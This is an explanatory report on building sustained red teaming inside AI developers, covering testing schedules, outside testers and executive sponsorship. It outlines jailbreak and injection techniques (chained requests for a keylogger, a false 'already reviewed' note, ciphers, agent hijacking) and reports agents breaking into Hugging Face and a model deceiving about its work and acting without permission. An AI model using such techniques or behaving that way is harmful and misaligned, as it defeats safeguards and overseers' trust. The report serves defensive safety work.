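# Organisational support for sustained red teaming during AI development

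## Red teaming inside an AI developer

Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find out how it fails. The people who do it, often with automated tools, are called a red team. In artificial intelligence (AI), they usually target a large language model and the product a company has built around it. A large language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write prose, answer questions or produce computer code. A red team might try to coax a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent. It might also hide an instruction in a web page to see whether an AI agent follows it. An AI agent is a model that uses tools and works through a series of steps with little human direction.

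Many AI companies now do red teaming internally, but the amount of work involved varies widely. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a comment to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that some organisations ran a single round of attacks, while others ran several and used the early rounds to choose where to focus the later ones. Some teams worked inside the company before release, and others queried a model that was already public. Time, computing power and access varied with who was on the team.

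### From war games to language models

The idea of red teaming is older than computers. The Catholic Church's devil's advocate argued against candidates for sainthood, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) likens this role to the military red teams that tried to infiltrate their own side's front lines. By the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the US military was using a "red team" to model the Soviet Union's behaviour and a "blue team" to represent the United States. Computer security adopted both terms. In the exercises that *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025) describes, the red team carries out cyberattacks and the blue team defends against them. Security specialists sometimes distinguish red teaming from penetration testing, in which experts look for holes in a particular computer system. Red teamers first consider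 who the adversary is and which weaknesses would be useful to them.

AI developers adopted red teaming late. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) defined a red team exercise as a "structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in a plan, organization, or technical system". They recommended that organisations developing AI run such exercises on their own systems and share the tools and practices that worked. They wrote that a growing number of industry laboratories already had dedicated red teams, but that good practice was at an early stage and few developers had expertise in threat modelling, which means setting out who might attack a system and how.

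Few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term "red teaming" when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise held up to then. The same year, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published *What is Red Teaming?*, which defines the practice as a structured process of probing AI systems and products for "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". This definition is broader than the usual one in computer security, where a team looks for a way to break in, because a language model can also do harm by giving a dangerous answer to an ordinary user's question.

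The wider meaning of red teaming is not settled. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff of outside testing firms described it as simulated attack aimed at technical risks. Other practitioners emphasised catching harmful content early, and one compared red teams to security guards. In April 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC registered a new project for a technical specification, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* (2025), whose planned scope includes common definitions.

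### Benchmarks, audits and monitoring

Three other activities sit close to red teaming. Take a company that sells a coding assistant and does not want it to write malware.

A benchmark evaluation gives every model the same fixed set of tasks so that people can compare the scores. For example, a developer might give its assistant 500 programming problems, use a second program to check every answer, and report the percentage correct. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends such tests particularly for organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that the tests cannot meet every objective.

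Now a red teamer tests the same assistant. She asks for a program that secretly records a victim's keystrokes, and the assistant refuses. She then asks for a tool that measures her own typing speed, a way to run it without a visible window, and a way to email herself the log, basing each request on the previous answer. By the end of the afternoon, she has the malware. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, counts this freedom to adapt to the particular system as a key advantage of red teaming over benchmarks. It adds that a red team's failure to find a problem does not show that the risk is low.

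An audit starts from a claim or a rule. If the company has announced that it tested the assistant for malware before release, an auditor compares the announcement with the records of what staff did. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that an audit could also examine the quality of the red teaming. Monitoring takes place while the system is in use. For example, software flags an account that has requested forty variants of a keystroke recorder, and staff suspend it.

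Red teaming overlaps somewhat with other kinds of testing. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies, excludes "red-team testing" from its scope as a separate activity, yet counts some automated tests of whether a model refuses requests as red-team testing. Red teaming can also supply material for measurement. When Microsoft red teamed its Bing chatbot before release, the failures its testers found by hand became seeds for large measurement datasets.

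### One development cycle

Bengio and colleagues divide AI development into stages, from data collection to updates after release, and stress that the stages overlap. The kinds of failure a red team can look for change from stage to stage.

**Pretraining.** Staff first collect and filter the training data. The model then learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. A red team can probe a checkpoint to find out what the model already knows, for instance to check whether a filter kept dangerous laboratory protocols out of the data.

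Finding out what a model can do takes some skill, because a poor answer may mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that the tester asked badly. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's abilities through prompts, tools or further training. Without it, testers can seriously underestimate a model.

**Post-training.** Next the developer trains the model to follow instructions, reason through problems and refuse certain requests. It typically alternates between training and testing until the results meet its specification. The red team now needs two versions of the model. To find out what harm the model could help with, it uses a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. To find out how hard it is to get that help, it attacks the version that does refuse.

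Engineers then connect the model to a chat window, search tools, filters and other software. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account controls meant to prevent harm from a model. Microsoft's work on GPT-4, a case study collected by the Frontier Model Forum, shows how the target changes once these are in place. In the first round, more than 20 specialists from fields including law, policy, engineering and security explored the raw model without Microsoft's own safeguards. In the second, more than 50 attacked the Bing chatbot in weekly sprints with its safeguards switched on. They found risks that were not on the list from the first round.

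**Internal deployment.** A developer's own staff and systems often use a model before the public can. An AI agent that helps engineers may be able to read the company's code, run programs and use the engineers' passwords. A red team can test whether malicious instructions planted in a file redirect the agent, whether the agent uses access its task doesn't require, and whether anyone notices when it does.

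Before release, the red team attacks the configuration that outsiders will use, including the rules on who may open an account. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to red-team GPT-4 in August 2022 and eventually had 41, in fields from chemistry to education. They tested early versions of the model and safeguards that were still being developed. OpenAI summarised the results in a system card, a document that a developer publishes with a model to report how it was tested and what the testers found.

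After release, developers continue to fine-tune the model (train it further on selected data), connect it to new sources of information and adjust its filters. Any of these changes can reintroduce a vulnerability that engineers had fixed. To catch this, the team keeps past failures as regression tests and reruns them on every later version.

### Who takes part

An internal red team consists of employees whose job is to attack the developer's own AI systems. Brundage and colleagues thought in-house expertise was valuable for any organisation that could afford it, because AI systems differ so much in their properties and risks. Such a team can usually automate some of its attacks. In an early experiment at Google DeepMind, researchers used one language model to generate roughly 500,000 opening questions to find ones that would draw offensive replies from another model.

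Other staff normally fix the flaws that red teamers find. Model engineers, who run the training, can change the data or the refusal training. Product engineers can change the filters, permissions and interface. The safety leadership consists of managers above both groups who judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and advise on whether a model may move to its next stage. The executive sponsor, who may be one of these managers or someone more senior, secures the red team's resources, protects its independence and brings its findings to those who decide. Military writing on red teams has long described this role.

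Companies also contract outside testers for a fixed piece of work, often because the testers have expertise that staff lack. Over six months in 2023, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts to test whether its models could help someone cause biological harm. Anthropic's staff taught the experts how to get past refusals and gave them a secure interface without the public product's monitoring and enforcement tools.

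Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, also test models on behalf of the public. Nine countries and the European Union cooperate on methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which dates from November 2024.

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer for a period with access to internal systems. A contracted tester may see only a model through an interface, while an embedded assessor can also look at how the company uses the model and how staff responded to earlier findings.

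### Point-in-time and sustained testing

A point-in-time test is a single, bounded test of one version of a system, usually run shortly before release. In sustained red teaming, a standing team repeatedly tests the system during training, internal use, release and later changes, using the findings from each round to inform the next.

| | Point-in-time test | Sustained red teaming |
| --- | --- | --- |
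| How many versions do the testers see? | One, usually the candidate for release | Many: checkpoints, internal versions, the released product and its updates |
| Who keeps the knowledge? | The testers, apart from what they put in their report | The standing team, which carries it into the next round |
| Does anyone retest the fixes? | Only if the company arranges another test | The team does, and keeps the old attack as a regression test |
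| Can a result still change the design? | Close to release, mostly the filters, the access rules or the date | Early on, also the data and the training |

Suppose testers discover that a model refuses a dangerous question in English but answers it in Welsh. In a point-in-time test, their work ends once they have reported this and the engineers have responded. Someone else then has to find out whether the repair works and survives the next update. A standing team would try Welsh again after the repair, probably try Basque too, and add both to the list of attacks that every later version has to withstand. Timing also affects the repair. Engineers can add Welsh examples to the refusal training midway through post-training, but a week before release they may have time only for a filter.

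Much red teaming falls between point-in-time and sustained testing. In its weekly sprints on Bing, Microsoft repeatedly tested a changing product, but only for a limited part of the product's life. A company can also commission a point-in-time test from outsiders while its own team continues testing. How often a model needs testing depends on how much it changes between rounds, not on which term describes the testing.

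### What the company has to supply

*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes most red teaming of generative AI as four steps: gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the evidence to reduce that behaviour and test future models. The red team does not fully control any of these steps, because others pay the group, grant the access and employ the engineers who act on the evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that teams with limited access or resources often miss flaws, and that the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all significantly change the result.

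A company that wants sustained red teaming therefore has to provide several things:

- time in the development schedule, at points where a finding can still alter what happens next;
- an executive sponsor, and a written mandate that says what the team may test and who must answer it;
- the models themselves, including checkpoints and helpful-only versions, with the internal documents that explain them;
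- compute, meaning the chips and processing time that attacks and elicitation consume;
- staff with the right skills, and engineers with time to fix what they find;
- test environments that contain a model while the team provokes it into misbehaving;
- working arrangements for outside assessors, who need much of the same access without being employees.

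## When to test during development

A company that tests its model only once, shortly before release, learns how that version behaves. As its engineers keep changing the product, the result gradually stops describing what customers use.

New versions of a model are not reliably safer than old ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which the company released in September 2026, reports that the model did better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. The results for Opus 5 in these areas therefore did not hold for the new model.

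A model can also cause harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from known misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, is more likely to come from use of its models inside the company than from customers' use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" level of capability, even if the company never plans to release it. A test of the release candidate comes too late to inform those safeguards.

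Late discoveries are also expensive. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the better attempts) for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), tightening the research environments caused significant costs and delays. Some of that work would have cost money at any time, but doing it in August meant stopping training that was already under way.

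The following month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning, so it kept the result of pretraining. If testers had found the problem early in post-training, OpenAI might have lost only part of a training run rather than a whole release.

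### A flaw that enters in week 8

Suppose a company takes 26 weeks to develop a model. In week 8, engineers add a batch of example conversations to the post-training data, and the model learns from them to obey anyone who claims to be a system administrator. Suppose also that each red-team test has a 0.6 probability of catching this flaw. (These numbers are made up.)

A single test in week 25 has a 40% chance of missing the flaw. If the team instead tests in weeks 10, 15, 20 and 25, and the tests are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%.

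This comparison is a bit unfair, because four tests cost more than one. If the company instead ran four independent tests in week 25, it would also miss the flaw 2.6% of the time. But spreading the tests out gives the engineers more time to fix what the team finds.

| Test in week | Probability that the team has found the flaw | Weeks left before release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 60% | 16 |
| 15 | 84% | 11 |
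| 20 | 93.6% | 6 |
| 25 | 97.4% | 1 |

With the tests spread out, there is an 84% chance that engineers have at least 11 weeks to respond. That is long enough to remove the bad conversations and repeat some of the training. With all four tests in week 25, they have one week.

Early tests can't catch flaws introduced later. Only two of the four tests can catch a flaw introduced in week 18, and there is a 16% chance that both miss it. Only the last test can catch a flaw introduced in week 22. A company that makes many changes in the final month should do more of its testing then.

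The 2.6% figure also depends heavily on the tests being independent. Suppose the team repeats the same attacks in English each time, and half of all flaws are easy to find this way while the other half are hard. If each test catches an easy flaw with probability 0.9 and a hard one with probability 0.3, the average is still 0.6. But four tests now miss an easy flaw 0.01% of the time and a hard one 24% of the time, so they miss about 12% of flaws overall, rather than 2.6%. In the extreme case, the attacks always find the same 60% of flaws, so repeating them adds nothing and the team still misses 40%.

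Varying the methods helps more than repeating them. Suppose a second team is good at finding the flaws that the first team finds hard, and vice versa. If each team runs two of the four tests, any given flaw has a 0.9 chance of being caught by each of one team's tests and a 0.3 chance with each of the other's. The chance that all four tests miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.5%. Real teams won't complement each other this neatly, but a sustained programme should change its attackers, languages and tools between rounds, while keeping the old attacks as regression tests.

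### How long testers have had

Outside testers have often had about a week to test a model before deployment. Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. Many entries concern METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own. Others concern the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology.

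| Model and launch date | Testers | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to the system card, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks of work, with access from four weeks before launch |
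| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | access from 7 days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI and CAISI | 8 days for AISI, a week for CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI and CAISI | 3 working days for AISI, a week for CAISI |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Chen compiled the list with the help of an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, and spot-checked and corrected its work, so individual figures could contain errors. Many developers disclose no durations, so the list may not represent the industry. It covers outside testers, whose work is partly capability measurement, and contains little information about how long developers' own red teams had. Access time can also overstate working time, since a tester who receives a model seven days before launch may have to report well before then.

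Some testing periods are longer. Chen infers that outside red teamers had about two and a half months to test GPT-4o before OpenAI launched it in May 2024. This roughly matches OpenAI's statement, in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, that more than 100 outside red teamers had snapshots from different stages of training for "several months". Microsoft's red team tested GPT-5 for several weeks across multiple checkpoints, although Chen points out that Microsoft is not an independent tester because it is OpenAI's largest investor.

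Most of the other periods are shorter than the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice calls appropriate for most systemic risks. With only a week, a team can run attacks it has already built, but has little time to invent new ones. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before launch. Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment.

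By November 2026, OpenAI had agreed to a much longer arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz describes a six-person team from Apollo that will work within OpenAI for four months, examining training and internal use as well as finished models.

### Repeated rounds with AISI and CAISI

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of repeated testing by AISI and CAISI. These are probably the most detailed public descriptions of repeated testing by outsiders.

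OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models and its internal policy on biological misuse. AISI could also read the reasoning that the monitoring models wrote out while judging a conversation (their chain of thought). OpenAI switched off some safeguards during testing so that AISI could attack the remaining parts separately, and it stopped banning the testers' accounts.

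AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past the safeguards on many different harmful requests. It would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguards, and AISI would attack again. The teams met roughly weekly. AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, or retrained its classifiers (programs that sort content into permitted and forbidden). Some flaws were in the product's configuration and let malicious content enter or leave without passing through moderation. Testing the model alone would not have revealed them.

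CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Early access helped its team understand how the system fitted together before they attacked the released version. The team found two security vulnerabilities but initially thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, the team combined them with a hijacking attack, in which an attacker uses malicious content to take control of an AI agent. The combination worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

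This example shows how extra time can help testers. A team whose access ended when it first judged the vulnerabilities harmless would have reported that the product withstood the attack. It is harder to generalise from the speed of the repair, because OpenAI gives no repair times for AISI's dozen or more reports. Some of those reports led to new training, which may well have taken much longer.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for attempted jailbreaks. Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI several early versions, then newer ones as it improved them. The testers received models with no safeguards, models with full safeguards and models in between, so that they could develop an attack on an easy target and adapt it to harder ones. They could also see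 the classifiers' scores and use them to judge how close an attack had come to succeeding.

In one early version, the testers got past the classifier by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the content. Anthropic patched this. The testers also hid harmful requests in ciphers, or split a forbidden string into harmless-looking pieces. One universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges so effectively that Anthropic redesigned its safeguard architecture instead of patching the single attack. The testers later built a system that automatically refined weak jailbreaks into stronger ones. They found vulnerabilities before and after deployment. Anthropic does not say how long the repairs took.

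Both companies concluded that continuing work finds more than a single evaluation does. OpenAI also reports AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

But nobody gave an equally skilled team the same number of hours in a single block to see whether it would find as much. OpenAI was also running other tests at the time, including three campaigns that totalled more than 5,000 hours, and these may account for some of the improvement. The testers also had unusually good access, so it's hard to separate the effect of returning repeatedly from the effect of seeing the safeguards' design. AISI's post, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, credits that access with helping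 its evaluations. NIST, of which CAISI is part, attributes concrete security improvements to the testing, but all four organisations took part in it and had reasons to present it as a success.

I think the individual cases are still decent evidence for repeated testing, because in several of them the later attack depended on something the testers had learned earlier. But they don't show how many rounds a company should pay for.

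### Placing the tests

Developers already spread out some of their testing. Three early safety policies that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares typically put evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. In November 2026, Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reported that companies were investing in internal tests for use throughout development. For the 26-week model, a workable schedule looks like this:

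1. Choose fixed checkpoints before training starts. If pretraining ends in week 6, the team tests the base model then to find out what it knows. In weeks 10 and 15, it tests post-training checkpoints to find out what the model will agree to do. Each test should come shortly before a decision, such as whether to start the next training run.
2. Write down which changes require an extra test. The list should include new training data, new tools, wider permissions and altered safeguards. The team then tests whatever the change could have affected. If engineers let the model read email, the team sends it emails with hidden instructions. If they retrain a filter, the team reruns the attacks that the old filter stopped.
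3. Test the model before internal deployment, with the tools and permissions that staff will give it. In the example, this happens in week 20, and staff start using the model in week 21 if the results are acceptable.
4. Freeze a release candidate and test it. If engineers freeze it at the start of week 22, insiders and outsiders have four weeks before the test ends in week 25. They should report serious findings immediately, because a report that arrives at the end leaves one week for repairs. If engineers alter the candidate, the team reruns the regression tests and attacks the altered part again.
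5. Keep testing after release. The team retests each update, and also repeats its work at set intervals, because attackers invent new methods even when the product stays the same.

Some triggers need less than a full round. An automated set of regression tests might take a few hours and can run on every new version. A new tool might justify a few days of human attacks, and a release candidate several weeks. Automation is making the frequent tests more thorough. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks. The goal was for the system to match or exceed what all the bounty participants could find together against Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic counted the goal as complete in October 2026, though this is its own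 assessment.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* proposes red teaming at all seven stages of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team asks whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do. During design, it asks how users might game the system and whether the planned monitoring would work. At the data stage, it examines where the data came from and whether someone could have poisoned it, and during development it checks the outside code that the work depends on. At deployment, it tests what happens when an update fails and engineers have to restore the old version. During maintenance, it looks for gradual changes in behaviour and for false alarms so frequent that staff have begun to ignore them. At retirement, it asks what happens to stored data and whether the next team will receive the record of past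 failures.

No experiment supports the proposal, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* acknowledges that it would be difficult to coordinate and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer fully to AI. A small team could not do all of it well. But the inception and design questions need only a few meetings and no model. If a red teamer asks in week 1 why the assistant needs permission to delete files, the engineers may leave that permission out.

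### Calendar triggers and change triggers

A calendar trigger starts a test at fixed intervals, such as every three months, while a change trigger starts one when engineers alter the system.

Testing on a fixed schedule makes it easier to reserve staff and computing power, and nobody has to argue that a particular change is important enough to test. It also catches the combined effect of many small changes that didn't seem to need a test individually. Perhaps its biggest advantage is that it can expose gaps nobody knows about. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. If the first check of those safeguards missed the contractors, a policy of testing after changes might not have prompted anyone to look again. Quarterly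 test attacks through every route into the model would have had several chances to find the gap.

Testing on a fixed schedule can leave a flaw in place for a long time. Suppose a team tests every 13 weeks and a flaw enters at a random moment. The next test is, on average, 6.5 weeks away. If each test independently has a 0.6 probability of catching the flaw, the team needs an average of 1/0.6 tests, or about 1.67. The additional 0.67 tests add nearly 9 weeks, so the flaw lasts about 15 weeks on average. Testing after each change can bring the first test forward to within days of the flaw's arrival, but if that test misses it, the next one may not come until the next change.

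Change triggers also depend on engineers recognising and reporting material changes. Engineers may have a reason not to report them, since doing so could delay their work. And changes tend to bunch up before a launch, when the red team is busiest.

Growth in training compute can also trigger tests. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary of the company's original policy, OpenAI planned to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute, which also counts improvements in training methods, doubled. If a 16-week run uses compute at a constant rate and the first test comes after week 1, the later tests come after weeks 2, 4, 8 and 16, so half the run passes between the last two. A compute trigger can also miss changes to permissions or filters, which can matter a lot but use hardly any compute.

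Combining the triggers covers most of these weaknesses. OpenAI combines them for its safety reports, though not necessarily for its red teaming. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that OpenAI reassesses at least every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models, and revises them if post-training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months. The whole development cycle in the example lasts six months, so a red team would need a shorter interval.

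Test dates counted back from a launch are less dependable. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. During a pause, a company may still train models and use them internally. If its only test is due four weeks before launch, delaying the launch also delays the test, while staff keep using an untested model.

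### Making further work depend on the results

A test in week 10 is of little use if training continues whatever the result. One way to prevent this is to require a safety case, which safety-critical industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

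OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. The training team writes the safety case. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that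 could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI must immediately activate a plan to pause all affected runs.

This would give red teamers two ways to influence training. Their results could support or undermine the original safety case, and a later finding could reopen it. Repeated testing matters because the model keeps changing after the leaders approve the run. A safety case from week 7 rests on evidence about the model at that point, which may be out of date by week 15.

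The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, and leave out internal and external deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a wider system in which a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal deployment, and another to move to external deployment. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases. Anthropic also has a review before internal deployment, and its August 2026 Risk Report has a section on it.

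OpenAI's executives hold the vetoes over training and have an interest in the model's success. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff. He thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but doubts they would be an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. When Bu wrote, OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice internally. A company that copies the procedure should record each review's decision and the test results used, so that someone can later check whether a bad result ever stopped training.

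### When a single test is the better choice

Point-in-time tests keep the target fixed, so everyone knows which version the results describe. If a team breaks a checkpoint 20 times in week 10 and its successor 12 times in week 15, the model may have improved, or the attackers may have been tired or less skilled. Running the same attacks with the same effort on two frozen versions makes it much easier to tell whether the model improved. The comparison between Claude Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 depends on this consistency.

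Outsiders who come in for one test are also less used to the product than a standing team, which may have stopped trying attacks that failed months ago. The standing team's regression tests can become misleading, because engineers who know the attacks may train the model to refuse those exact requests but not close variants. A one-off test with attacks the engineers have never seen can reveal this gap.

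A single test also costs less. For example, a company might adapt someone else's model to answer questions about train times, give it no access to customer accounts and update it once a year. That company probably doesn't need a standing red team. It could commission one careful test before each yearly update and run a small set of regression tests in between. Letting the assistant issue refunds would be a material change, so the company should test it again before customers can use that feature.

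## Securing an executive sponsor and a mandate

The test dates in the 26-week schedule will hold only if someone can stop a product manager from moving them. Suppose that in week 21 the product team asks to freeze the release candidate two weeks late so that engineers can finish a feature, which would cut the final test from four weeks to two. Red teamers seldom have the rank to refuse such a request, so they need an executive sponsor who can refuse it or take the dispute to someone who can.

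The sponsor also obtains the team's money, staff, compute and time, and defends these resources when another department runs short. Even after a public promise, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give alignment research 20% of the computing power it had then secured, a manager still has to turn the promise into processor hours. When a red teamer reports something that embarrasses a senior engineer, the sponsor makes sure that the engineer has no say in the red teamer's next promotion. The sponsor also takes serious findings to whoever can delay the release and brings an answer back to the team.

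Much of this job description comes from *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense. The board's task force wanted sponsors to give the team a broad but achievable brief, reject superficial analysis, and push other senior managers to tolerate dissent. Dissent is hard for junior staff because an engineer on a red team may have to challenge a chief engineer they used to work for and will soon work for again.

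The task force wrote this about red teams that challenge a whole organisation, which it thought someone like the chief executive should sponsor. For a team that challenges a single product, it named an operating executive or programme manager. A red team at an AI developer falls between the two, because a finding about one model can delay much of the company's business.

### Lessons from military red teams

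The Defense Science Board's chairman called the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best", and the task force listed typical reasons for failure. Some teams did not take the assignment seriously, and task force members recalled rarely receiving a clear objective when they had served on red teams. Some teams lost their independence because the bureaucracy absorbed them or because they tried to guess what the sponsor wanted to hear. Others were so far removed from the decision that nobody had to listen to them, or had so little contact with the people they were challenging that they became just another outside critic. A team could also lose decision makers' trust by leaking its findings.

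Fixing one of these problems can cause another. If a red team moves closer to the engineers so that they take it seriously, the engineers can more easily compromise its independence.

The US Navy seems to have managed this balance for about 30 years. In the early 1970s it set up a programme to find weaknesses in its ballistic-missile submarines that the Soviet Union could exploit. The task force attributed the programme's long life partly to stable funding, detailed access to the submarines' secrets and freedom to criticise. The programme also reported directly to a senior official who could order corrections and was outside the submarines' chain of management.

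Finding real weaknesses does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. A missile-defence programme asked small groups of young officers and engineers to invent countermeasures to American defences without using classified information. They often built the devices, and several worked well enough to demonstrate in flight tests. Yet after more than a dozen of these projects, the task force could not tell whether the programme had much effect on missile defence.

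The task force also examined a Japanese war game held in May 1942 to rehearse the attack on Midway. The presiding admiral set aside the umpires' rulings when they went against the Japanese side. When someone asked how the carriers would respond if an American carrier force appeared on their flank, the answer was vague. Nobody prepared for that possibility, and it happened in the battle. An AI company runs a similar risk if the executive responsible for a launch can also rewrite the red team's results.

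The task force called the sponsor's protection "top cover". This protection should guarantee that managers seriously consider the findings, although they are free to reject them.

Micah Zenko reached similar conclusions in his 2015 book *Red Team*, which drew on the experience of more than 100 practitioners. King's review, also titled *Red Team*, lists the book's six practices. The first is that the boss must buy in, which King considers probably the most important. The fifth is to be willing to hear bad news and act on it. In an interview with The Parallax, *Why cybersecurity’s future may be in the hands of the devil’s advocate*, Zenko explained that a team will not get the funding, time or reach it needs without the senior leader's interest. Senior leaders do not automatically buy in. The book recounts that when a Marine colonel presented a critical review to General Stanley McChrystal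 in Afghanistan, McChrystal accused the colonel of telling him how to run his war.

Zenko later qualified some of this. Six months after the book appeared, he wrote in *Five Red Team Insights for Leaders and Practitioners* that every senior leader claims to value dissent but remarkably few cultivate it. He added that this applied mainly to red teams that challenge decisions, and less to those that probe computer systems. A decade later, in *Five Things Every Leader Should Know About Red Teaming*, Zenko (2025) advised leaders to use red teams early and rarely. He was writing about choices such as mergers and product launches, and explicitly set aside hackers' tests. A model in training changes every week, unlike a merger plan, so his advice is not an argument against sustained testing. It may still help a sponsor decide when to intervene, because a sponsor who fights over every minor finding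 will probably have less influence when a serious one arrives.

This literature consists of case histories and the judgement of experienced people. Neither the task force nor Zenko compared organisations that had a sponsor with similar ones that did not. Zenko also has a commercial interest in the subject, as a partner in a consultancy founded by McChrystal that offers red teaming.

### Seventeen interviews in China

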